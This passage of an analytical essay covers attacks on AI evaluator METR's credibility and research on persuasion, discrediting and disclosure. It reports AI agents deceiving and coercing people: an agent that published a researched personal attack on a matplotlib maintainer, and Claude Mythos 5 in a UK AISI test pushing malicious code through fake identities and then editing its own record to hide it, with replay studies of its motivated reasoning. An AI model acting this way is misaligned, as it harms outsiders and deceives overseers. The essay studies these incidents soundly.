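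Bak-Coleman doesn't claim to know what the donors want. He asks readers to imagine oil companies in place of AI companies, with a charity built on oil money paying the inspectors. He argues that most people would not call those inspectors independent, and that a non-profit in between would not change their minds. He thinks an evaluator needs to both be and look independent, because the public has to accept its judgement.

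He is right that METR's own policy includes a test of perception. But the test is what a reasonable person who has read the full details would think, so a false accusation does not make METR less independent just because many people believe it. That reader would learn that some of METR's money comes from donors with Anthropic shares, that others with no obvious stake also contribute, and that no company pays METR directly. Some reasonable people would still trust an assessment of Anthropic less. METR could help them decide how much to trust it by publishing the share of its budget that comes from investors in each company it assesses.

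Free tokens tie METR more closely to the companies. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits on the Hugging Face investigation. Gyges points out that AI companies sell tokens, so METR is accepting something worth money while refusing cash. This matters little if METR uses the tokens to test the company's own models, since inspectors do not normally buy the product they inspect. Tokens used for METR's general engineering are an ordinary gift, and METR could pay for those.

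### Effective altruism and open borders

Effective altruists did help build the field that METR works in. According to Scribner, the movement began with causes such as malaria prevention and later took up AI safety, and Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The movement's reputation suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known supporter, was convicted of fraud. None of this bears on the evidence from Hugging Face.

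A belief that AI could be catastrophic is more relevant. METR states on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems and that this could happen too fast for anyone to respond. Someone who believes this may see a threat where others see a software fault. The belief should have little effect when an investigator counts messages, and more when the investigator judges what agents were trying to do or how likely a disaster is. A reviewer who doubts the danger could check those judgements. The officials who attacked effective altruism proposed no such check and identified no finding that the movement had distorted.

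In its report, which is even less specific, the Foundation complains that METR's chief executive has supported "fringe ideological positions like open borders", and that METR works with RAND, which receives more than half its funding from the federal government. The chief executive's opinion on immigration has no bearing on how many agents used a message board. RAND's federal funding would matter if METR were judging the federal government. Gyges instead objected that RAND's grant may have passed on Coefficient's money.

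Most of the Foundation's comparison with social media is about people outside METR. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested alternatives to Facebook's ban on Trump, such as delaying his posts, and later advised an OpenAI programme on involving the public in setting rules for AI. The Foundation worries that experts who define "safe" AI will gain power over what chatbots tell people. That is a legitimate concern about anyone who rates a chatbot's political answers, but it has little to do with METR's work, which is mainly testing what agents can do and whether their developers can control them.

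### The case that evaluations serve the companies

Gyges's argument does not depend on effective altruism. A bank supervisor works for the government, and a banker who lies to one can go to prison. METR can enter Anthropic only because Anthropic lets it, and METR's staff know the company could send them away. Gyges thinks Anthropic should at least have signed a contract giving a professional auditor oversight powers that a court would enforce. Amodei could make real regulation seem less necessary by presenting METR as something like a regulator. Gyges goes further and calls the comparison a "malicious lie", but the newsletter offers no evidence about Amodei's intentions.

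METR's small size is another problem. Gyges says it has about 35 employees, only some of whom test models, while Anthropic has thousands of staff and millions of users. A team that small can miss a great deal. This doesn't make the faults it reports any less real, but it does mean that finding no faults is weaker evidence that there are none. METR plans to spend part of its new money on risk assessments and incident investigations, which should help.

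Some readers in the AI safety community made a related complaint about the Hugging Face report. They said that OpenAI chose the dates and the questions, could redact the text, and could decline to invite METR next time, and then got the good publicity of an independent investigation. Several of them praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

The best evidence for this complaint is a footnote by the investigators. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this worry "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their main claims, but readers cannot tell which sentences they would have written differently if the law had required OpenAI to give them access.

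This charge passes every applicable test. The investigators themselves acknowledge that it is true, and it concerns the text of the finding. A law giving investigators access after a serious incident would largely address it. Critics would presumably make the same charge against any evaluator in METR's position, including a commercial auditor with no ties to effective altruism.

METR still had reasons to accept the terms. Without its investigators, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, and METR explained the limits of its report in enough detail for critics to use them. When some people had earlier described METR as an auditor, it clarified that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots and that nobody should regard either model as audited. Correcting Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors would have been consistent with that clarification.

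### How critics tested the time-horizon graph

METR is best known for a graph showing the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its researchers time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to models. They then estimate the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds about half the time. This "time horizon" has risen quickly, and many people have used it to predict when AI will be able to do most office work.

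*How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons fell in 2025. The subjects of those tasks were also public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to, and raise its score more than its general ability.

Fourteen tasks is a small sample. If a model solves 7 of 14, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. If it solves 70 of 140, the range narrows to about 42% to 58%. METR's estimate also uses results from shorter and longer tasks, so its actual uncertainty is different, but a few results in the range that matters can still move the curve noticeably.

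*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticized the same shortage of long tasks and argued that the graph made its wide margins of error hard to see. It also complained that METR had not tested two popular coding tools. A reader pointed out that METR had tested them and found no difference, and the post now marks that complaint as a mistake. A METR employee also replied to the post. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argued more broadly that the test's design could not justify the importance people gave the test.

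These critics examined METR's tasks and calculations, so it was possible to show which side was wrong. Both posts that counted the long tasks also expressed respect for METR's work. The writers' donors and friends were not at issue, and METR could have answered the posts without mentioning its own.

In November 2026 METR published a new version. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge in the rest of their title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the change but thought much more work was needed. Longer tasks help with the small sample, but they don't prevent developers from training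 on similar problems. To prevent that, METR would have to keep the subjects secret or replace the tasks often.

### Alarmist and captured at once

The administration portrayed the AI safety movement as alarmist, Gyges portrayed METR as captured, and Bass made both accusations. In his account, frightening reports attract money to the safety movement and make Anthropic's models seem powerful, while METR's ties to investors stop it from harming the company.

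No result could count against this theory. Its proponents can say that METR feeds the fear that helps Anthropic when it warns about the company, and protects the shares when it reassures people. The simpler charges can be checked against what METR has published. If METR always raised the alarm, it would not have reported in November that its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nor is it true that METR never criticises Anthropic, since it found the company's reasoning inadequate in May.

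These examples rule out only the extreme versions of the charges. METR could still lean slightly towards alarm or towards the companies, and a few reports are not enough to tell. A better check would be to give the same evidence to a second team, with different funders and no friends at the company, and compare its conclusions with METR's.

The two charges also threaten different findings. The charge of alarmism does most harm to METR's warning that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, because readers cannot see most of the evidence. The charge of capture does most harm to METR's agreement that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Both charges do less harm to the Hugging Face finding. Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack and reported it to the police, and OpenAI published its own account, so readers can believe the attack took place without trusting METR.

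### Whether the campaign worked

METR kept its access. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on September 30, nine days after the Foundation's report. Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access in mid-October. A week later METR published the results of a three-week test that found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. METR had announced the $71 million before the attacks began, so it isn't evidence of whether they had any effect.

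The companies' continued support is also ambiguous, because critics who think METR is captured would expect companies to keep inviting it. Anthropic did spread the work more widely by naming the biosecurity group SecureBio as another evaluator and opening talks with Hugging Face. It may have done so to answer the criticism or because it needed people with other skills.

The campaign may have had more effect inside the government. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. Other people were suggesting replacements, including the programmer John Carmack, and Musk wanted American and Chinese companies to review each other's models. A rival company would have a far larger conflict of interest than METR does. Curi's report does not show whether these officials began to distrust METR because of the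 September attacks or already distrusted it.

Polls on how worried Americans are about AI don't measure trust in the people who test it, since someone can fear AI and also distrust its testers. A useful poll would ask people whether they had heard of METR and believed its findings, then ask them again after an attack on its credibility. Most people would probably not recognise the name, so the opinions of a few hundred legislators, officials and journalists may matter more than the public's.

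At least one group of legislators took METR seriously enough to ask for its evidence. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the passages the company had removed from METR's assessment of its research. White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White broadly accepted METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the full report, conceding that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

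## AI agents as authors of attacks on reviewers

People wrote the September 2026 charges against METR, and they had to look up its donors and staff, draft an accusation and find readers for it. AI agents can now do all of this with little help, and two incidents in 2026 gave an early idea of the results. In both, the target was a maintainer, someone who decides which changes an open-source software project accepts. Like an AI evaluator, a maintainer examines other people's work and sometimes has to give them an unwelcome answer.

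### The post about a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he closed a contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The programmer Willison (2026) described the contribution as a clearly AI-generated response to a request for a minor speed improvement. He thought the agent was running on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act online by itself. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reported that the task was open only to human contributors.

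The agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. According to *When Bots Byte Back*, the agent had researched his coding history and personal information, and it accused him of discrimination, insecurity and gatekeeping. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

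That complaint was partly true, since the project had reserved the task for people and Shambaugh enforced the rule. The volunteers had the rule because they were struggling to read so much AI-generated code. Someone could reasonably argue that it was a bad rule, but Shambaugh's supposed insecurity has no bearing on that question.

Writers disagree about how much the agent did by itself. Researchers at Anthropic (2026) treated it as autonomous and called the case a "real-world warning sign" because the agent had tried to coerce a person into reversing a decision. 404 Media more cautiously called it an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that people had posed as AI on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agent's owner may have ordered the post or may have left the agent running unattended. The case would show an AI starting an attack on its own initiative only if the owner hadn't ordered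 the post. Even if the owner had, it would still mean that one person could get a researched personal attack by typing a request.

The victim of such an attack may also have nobody to hold responsible, whereas Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss knew that Rudy Giuliani was the person to sue. *Scott Shambaugh and the PR Rejection That Became a Reputation Attack*, an entry in an online archive of incidents, notes how long it took for an accountable owner of the agent to appear.

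Shambaugh complained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Ars Technica's article about the attack quoted him as writing things he had never written. The site admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes and withdrew the article. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI agents, so he guessed that the writers had asked a chatbot for quotes and that it had made some up when it could not open the page.

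In a passage quoted on the blog jmason.ie (2026), Shambaugh had already worried about how AI systems would read the accusation. He hoped that a person who found the post would ask him about it or check the project's public record, but he wondered what another agent would do. Evaluators should consider this too, because if Shambaugh's guess is right, blocking AI systems from their websites may leave those systems with only the critics' version, or with nothing to stop them from making one up.

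### The fake accounts in the British institute's test

The second incident happened during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

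In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, and the institute stopped every run within about an hour. It found no real-world harm, but conceded that several cases came close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being careful.

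Mythos 5 invented supporters to get its code approved. Unlike the matplotlib agent, it did not try to damage anyone's reputation, but an agent could also invent supporters for an accusation.

Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive people. But AISI had given it open internet access, switched off the developer's safeguards against cyberattacks, and not told it to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains what happened, because agents sometimes behaved the same way even when they had the instructions they needed.

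Willison was surprised that AISI had put no limits on the agents' network access, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. He identified a specific fault that AISI could correct, and the institute is now adding network controls and live monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

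Anthropic had an interest in how people divided the blame between its model and the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first statement, in August, in which the company called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate such agents safely. That drew attention to the test more than to the model. By October the company was much more critical of the model, calling its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

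*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

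The researchers think Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it favoured whichever conclusion let it finish the task. For example, it took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks this way, but their evidence is indirect.

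They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while no other model exceeded 8%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is harder to interpret because it usually stated in its reasoning that the results were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. AISI's researchers do not think their data can settle the question.

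Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses on the same day, but they had shared findings while they worked, so their agreement on other points is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent inquiries. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. In its summary of the investigation, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

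### How well AI persuades people

Neither agent got its code accepted through ordinary review, and the one in AISI's test also failed to persuade the maintainer. Controlled experiments give a better idea of how persuasive AI can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The exchanges typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and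 could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| AI systems | About 13 points |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's advantage, but its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write about as slowly and briefly as a person. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters before coaching. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them.

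False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and participants were very bad at spotting the false ones. This is worrying for anyone who has to answer accusations, because a list of thirty charges takes far longer to check than to read. But the study did not vary accuracy independently of other factors, so it does not prove that a false charge persuades as well as a true one.

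In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Effects on donations were no longer detectable after about four and a half months. AISI funded the research and employs several of the researchers, and it could benefit from finding a dangerous ability because its work is to look for them. The data and analysis code are public, but most of the transcripts are not.

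None of the experiments tested an attack on an institution's credibility. Most people have an opinion about taxes or immigration but have probably never heard of METR, so a first accusation might be unusually effective. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, which is consistent with this. But they paid people to take part in a long conversation, and people rarely give a stranger's accusation online 14 minutes of attention. Their human persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A legislator who can ask a trusted adviser about METR may be harder to persuade.

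The arithmetic from the start of this subject gives a rough idea of what such a shift could do. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that an evaluator always raises the alarm, and an AI raises that suspicion by 13 percentage points. The listener's confidence in a warning would fall from about 54% to 43%. If only two points of extra suspicion remained ten months later, confidence would be back to about 52%. Points on an opinion scale are not probabilities, so these numbers are not a forecast. They do suggest that timing matters, since a doubt that fades within a year can still decide a vote held soon after it is raised.

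### Cheaper attacks and more effective ones

With AI, attacks take less money and labor. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33 in wages, and each canvasser could hold only one at a time. Monsanto needed staff, trade associations and friendly scientists to prepare its response to the cancer agency. Few people would have spent even an afternoon investigating a volunteer who turned down a small change to a charting library.

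Because AI agents reduce the effort an attack takes, more people become worth attacking. A campaign run by people will usually concentrate on a director or a well-known investigator. An agent could research everyone who signed an evaluation, including the most junior tester, and write a different accusation against each. It could also keep up the attacks for longer. The matplotlib agent kept posting about Shambaugh after its first attack, according to jmason.ie.

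It is much less clear that attacks by AI agents will work better than attacks by people. The campaigns against fact-checkers and vaccine advisers did most of their damage through official power. Jim Jordan could issue subpoenas, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. could dismiss a whole committee and Marco Rubio could refuse visas. An AI agent can do none of these things, though it could supply an official with accusations to use. Shambaugh could also defend himself more easily than an evaluator could, because anyone could look up the contribution and the rule he had applied. METR would find it harder to answer a false charge about its work at Anthropic if the evidence were in the redacted pages.

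In both 2026 incidents, an agent attacked a person who was obstructing its assigned work, though neither incident was a campaign against an AI evaluator. An evaluator whose report could delay a model's release would obstruct any agent working to get that model released, so developers have good reason to require a person's approval before such agents contact evaluators or publish anything about them.

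Attacks that take little effort to produce also give evaluators a new excuse to ignore criticism. An evaluator who receives fifty hostile messages may assume that software wrote them all, though some will come from people with valid complaints. An AI can also find a real error. If an agent reports that an evaluator has miscounted results, the evaluator can recount them without first identifying the sender.

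## What studies show about discrediting and defending a source

Critics of METR, the cancer agency and the vaccine advisers often attacked people's ties instead of their evidence. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested how well such attacks work. They asked 439 American psychology students to rate scientists' claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers, from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The test claims were invented or obscure so that nobody would have a firm opinion about them. Half of these stood alone, and each of the others came with one sentence criticising the study or the scientist. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states.

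| Criticism that followed the claim | Lost support, students | Lost support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 points | 0.93 points |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |
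| The scientist's degree came from a weak university | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The differences among the first four criticisms could be due to chance. Participants' support for the claim fell about as much when they learned that the fictional Dr. Martinez had been a paid consultant for the powder's maker as when they learned that his study had no control group.

The missing control group should count against the study more than the consulting fee. Without a control group, the study cannot show that the powder did anything, so a careful reader would ignore the study. The fee is only a reason to look for a second study. Participants either overreacted to the fee or did not appreciate how serious the missing control group was, and the experiment cannot show which.

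In this study, the accusation of faking data did no more damage than the other serious charges. Barnes and colleagues had expected it to do the most, because it discredits both the scientist and the evidence. They suggest that one charge may remove so much trust that a second has little further effect. If so, a critic who has already alleged a conflict of interest gains little by also checking the evidence, which is much harder work.

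The last two criticisms had no reliable effect. The researchers attribute this to people caring more about a scientist's honesty than about ability. It may also matter that the more damaging charges were specific facts, while "sloppy" was other people's opinion.

The experiment probably shows an accusation at its most effective, because participants had no reason to doubt the charges, heard no reply and gave their ratings immediately. Conflicts of interest had less effect in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, where a scientist lost some trust when the person who disagreed was an expert in the same field, but a vested interest made no significant difference by itself. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports that adding an attack on the source did not make a warning about deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated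 videos, more effective.

### What the 2009 climate emails did to trust

In November 2009, hackers released more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. Critics alleged that the emails showed scientists conspiring to manipulate data. Several investigations found no support for this. A few weeks later, news spread of an actual error in a report by the UN's climate panel, which had given the wrong date for the melting of Himalayan glaciers.

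Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities surveyed 1,001 Americans around the following New Year. According to *American opinion cools on global warming* (2010), trust in scientists as a source of information on global warming had fallen 8 points since autumn 2008, and the share who thought global warming was happening had fallen 14 points to 57%.

The emails cannot have caused all of this decline. Trust in television weather reporters fell by 10 points and trust in the mainstream news media by 11, although neither group had written the emails. The first survey also came more than a year before the release, so some of the decline may have happened earlier. Pew's polls provide a better comparison, because Pew asked its questions in October 2009, a month before the emails appeared, and again a year later. A writer at the Council on Foreign Relations found no statistically significant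 change between the two polls. The share of Pew's respondents who believed the earth was warming had fallen from 77% to 59%, but that drop began after January 2007 and ended before the scandal.

Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013) analysed the surveys in more detail in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* and found that the emails significantly reduced trust, mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. They also considered the poor economy, an unusual winter and shrinking news coverage as explanations for the wider decline. Their result is compatible with Pew's, since a loss limited to one part of the public may hardly move a national average. People who already distrusted climate scientists may also have cited the emails as their reason.

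Most Americans barely noticed the affair. *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, describes a June 2010 survey in which about a third of respondents remembered hearing something about the emails. Of those, 71% could not recall any details, so about one American in ten could. Only 9% said the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. Two years later, 35% thought scientists who blamed people for global warming had reached that conclusion dishonestly, for economic or political reasons. Far more people therefore suspected scientists' motives than cited the emails as a reason to distrust them.

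Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) reports that web searches rose during coverage of the scandal and soon returned to their earlier level. Searches measure curiosity rather than belief, but the Stanford group's surveys suggest that trust in scientists lasted. The share of Americans who trusted scientists at least moderately on environmental questions was 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020.

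British opinion may have changed more. YouGov (2013) found that the share of people who called climate change an urgent problem fell from 37% to 28% between 2009 and 2010, a much larger change than in its other surveys. A recession was also under way. In 2013, the British still trusted senior climate academics more than any other group to tell the truth about climate change.

These surveys suggest that a public attack on a well-known profession, even one with real emails to quote, mostly affects people who were already inclined to believe it. But the surveys describe the general public, and a legislator who wants a reason to reject a report can still use a scandal that most people forget.

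### Answering false claims about elections

In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of defending elections against false claims of fraud. They preregistered their trials, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

The first trial involved 3,772 Americans just before the 2022 midterms. One group read short articles about credible sources, meaning Republican judges, governors and other officials who had accepted Joe Biden's victory in 2020 against their party's interest. A second group read prebunking articles, which warned of false rumours about the coming election and explained safeguards such as the certification of voting machines. A third read about unrelated subjects. The researchers then ran a similar trial with 2,949 people in Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro had made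 false claims of fraud before losing the 2022 election. The credible sources in that trial included his son.

| Share who agreed | Unrelated articles | Credible sources | Prebunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans: Biden was the rightful winner | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Republicans only | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Brazilians: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Bolsonaro's warmest supporters only | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

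Both methods worked, and often worked best on the people most likely to believe the false claims. But more than half of Republicans still rejected Biden's victory. In Brazil, prebunking corrected beliefs about fraud better than the other method did.

Carey and colleagues questioned the Americans again in December and January. Most effects of the credible sources were no longer detectable, while prebunking still reduced some beliefs about fraud. But only 54% of the participants remained by January, and the later effects were not measurably smaller than the initial effects. The trial therefore cannot show how quickly the effects of either method faded.

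The third trial separated the two parts of prebunking, the facts and the warning. Some of the remaining Americans read only the facts about election security. Others first read a warning that "politically-motivated groups" were using misleading tactics to confuse voters. The share of Republicans who believed false statements about elections was 41% with neither message, 24% with the facts and the warning, and 20% with the facts alone. The facts alone also improved five of six broader measures, such as beliefs about how common fraud was, while the version with the warning significantly improved none. The difference between the two versions was usually too small to rule out chance, so the warning may not have done harm, but it clearly did not help much. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, offered an explanation in *'Prebunking' false election claims may boost trust in elections*, from Notre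 Dame's Lucy Institute. When people hear that someone may mislead them, he said, "they can become more skeptical of the message itself."

The prebunking articles came from the website of CISA, the cybersecurity agency that critics had accused of running a censorship network. CISA has since stopped helping states respond to election misinformation, so the method that worked in the trial no longer has its original source.

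A much longer lesson can change minds more. For *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues recruited 871 conservative Republicans in the last days before the 2024 election. Half worked through about 24 lessons on subjects such as ballot handling and non-citizen voting, with quizzes, an AI tutor and small payments for correct answers. The lessons rebutted false claims by both parties. The other half studied the branches of government in the same way.

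Confidence in elections rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the control group, and by about 15 among people who began with little confidence. Two weeks later, after Trump had won, the overall difference had fallen to about 3.5 points. This estimate is conservative because the researchers assumed that anyone who did not return had lost the whole gain. But the participants had agreed to a long study and earned an average of $8.85. Few voters will take a course on ballot handling, and the researchers do not claim that theirs could quickly be offered nationwide.

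### Warnings that make people doubt the truth as well

Other researchers try to protect people against misleading techniques in general, such as using fake experts or stirring up fear. They call this inoculation because people see a weakened example of the technique before a real one. In the online game Bad News, for instance, players pose as producers of fake news.

Early results looked good because players rated more false headlines as unreliable. But players could do this either by getting better at telling true headlines from false ones or by becoming more suspicious of all headlines. In an invented example, people read 100 true headlines and 100 false ones, and believe 70 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. After playing a game, they believe 60 true ones and 30 false ones. They now reject ten more false headlines but also ten more true ones, so they are more suspicious but no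 better at telling the two apart.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports that the game made players more inclined to rate posts as false but had little, if any, effect on their ability to tell true from false. Players may have believed the posts less, or they may only have used the rating scale more harshly. *Re-examining the bad news game* found no improvement in players' ability to tell true from false in a test with Indian headlines. In the largest of the earlier experiments it tabulates, with more than 14,000 players, this ability improved slightly, but general suspicion rose more than twice as much.

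Some kinds of inoculation work better. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* cites a review that found a modest improvement in people's ability to tell true from false. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a message that encouraged people to think about accuracy helped them recognise false arguments for delaying climate action, with little effect on how they judged true statements. The improvement was small, in that a person who had read the message would do better than one who had not about 53 times in 100.

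There is little evidence on how long the effects of inoculation last. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* reviewed 42 studies with 42,530 people. Of these studies, 35 measured the result immediately, and only 12 reported how well people told credible information from false.

An auditor should also be careful with this method because it could teach people to dismiss every alleged conflict of interest, including the real ones. Campaigns of manufactured distrust often make such allegations, but Gyges also made one to draw attention to real ties between METR and AI companies. Answering a single false charge avoids this problem. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* tested such answers in four EU countries and found that they reduced agreement with false claims by roughly 4 to 7 percentage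 points, whether people read them before or after the claim.

### What happens when experts disclose a conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest usually reduces trust somewhat. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* reviews earlier experiments in which readers thought less of research and the researchers when they learned that industry had paid for it. Larger payments reduced trust further. But patients were not much less willing to join clinical trials, so a lower rating in a survey does not always change what people do.

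Disclosing a conflict of interest may reduce trust less outside the laboratory. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a British study of how health professionals declare their interests, describes an American experiment in which patients received a letter about their doctors' financial ties. The patients felt better able to judge how those ties might affect their care, and their trust in doctors did not change overall. Among those who still remembered the letter three months later, about one in five reported trusting the doctor more, which is surprising and perhaps dangerous if the doctor's advice was biased.

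Ideally, a listener would discount advice only as far as a conflict of interest could have distorted it. The same British study summarises experiments, mostly on financial advice, in which people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict, even when the adviser's interests matched the client's and the advice was good. In another scenario, a doctor disclosed that a test would bring in a fee and then recommended against it. Trust rose, reasonably, because the advice went against the doctor's interest. Listeners can evidently use a disclosure sensibly when they can see which advice would benefit the adviser financially, but a bare list of donors helps them much less.

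People do not always treat a personal stake as a fault. In *When research is me-search*, readers trusted a fictional researcher slightly more if the researcher disclosed being personally affected by the subject, but they did not find the researcher's future findings significantly more credible.

Most of these experiments compared disclosing a tie with staying silent about it. An auditor under attack has a different choice, because if it stays silent, a hostile critic may reveal the tie. Barnes and colleagues' results suggest that this could seriously damage the auditor's credibility. The retracted Monsanto review shows that concealment can become a second, more serious charge. So losing some trust by disclosing a tie is probably a poor reason to hide it, although the experiments do not measure how much worse exposure would be.

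### Admitting doubt, and admitting mistakes

The evidence mostly suggests that admitting uncertainty doesn't reduce trust in a source, though experts often worry that it will make people stop listening. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experimental studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies found no significant effect in either direction. However, most used fictional communicators, and participants have little reason to care how certain a fictional expert is.

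How uncertainty is expressed affects trust in the number more than trust in the person who reports it. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics, some with a range and some without. The range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not affect trust in its source. In the four experiments summarised in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, saying in words that a figure was uncertain made it seem far more uncertain than giving a numerical range did. An evaluator who writes "between 20% and 35%" will therefore probably alarm readers less than one who writes that the true figure could be higher or lower.

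Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, reviewed 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly improved credibility, while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect. Both effects were tiny, but the chemical weapons inspectors might have lost some credibility if they had published their dissent in 2019.

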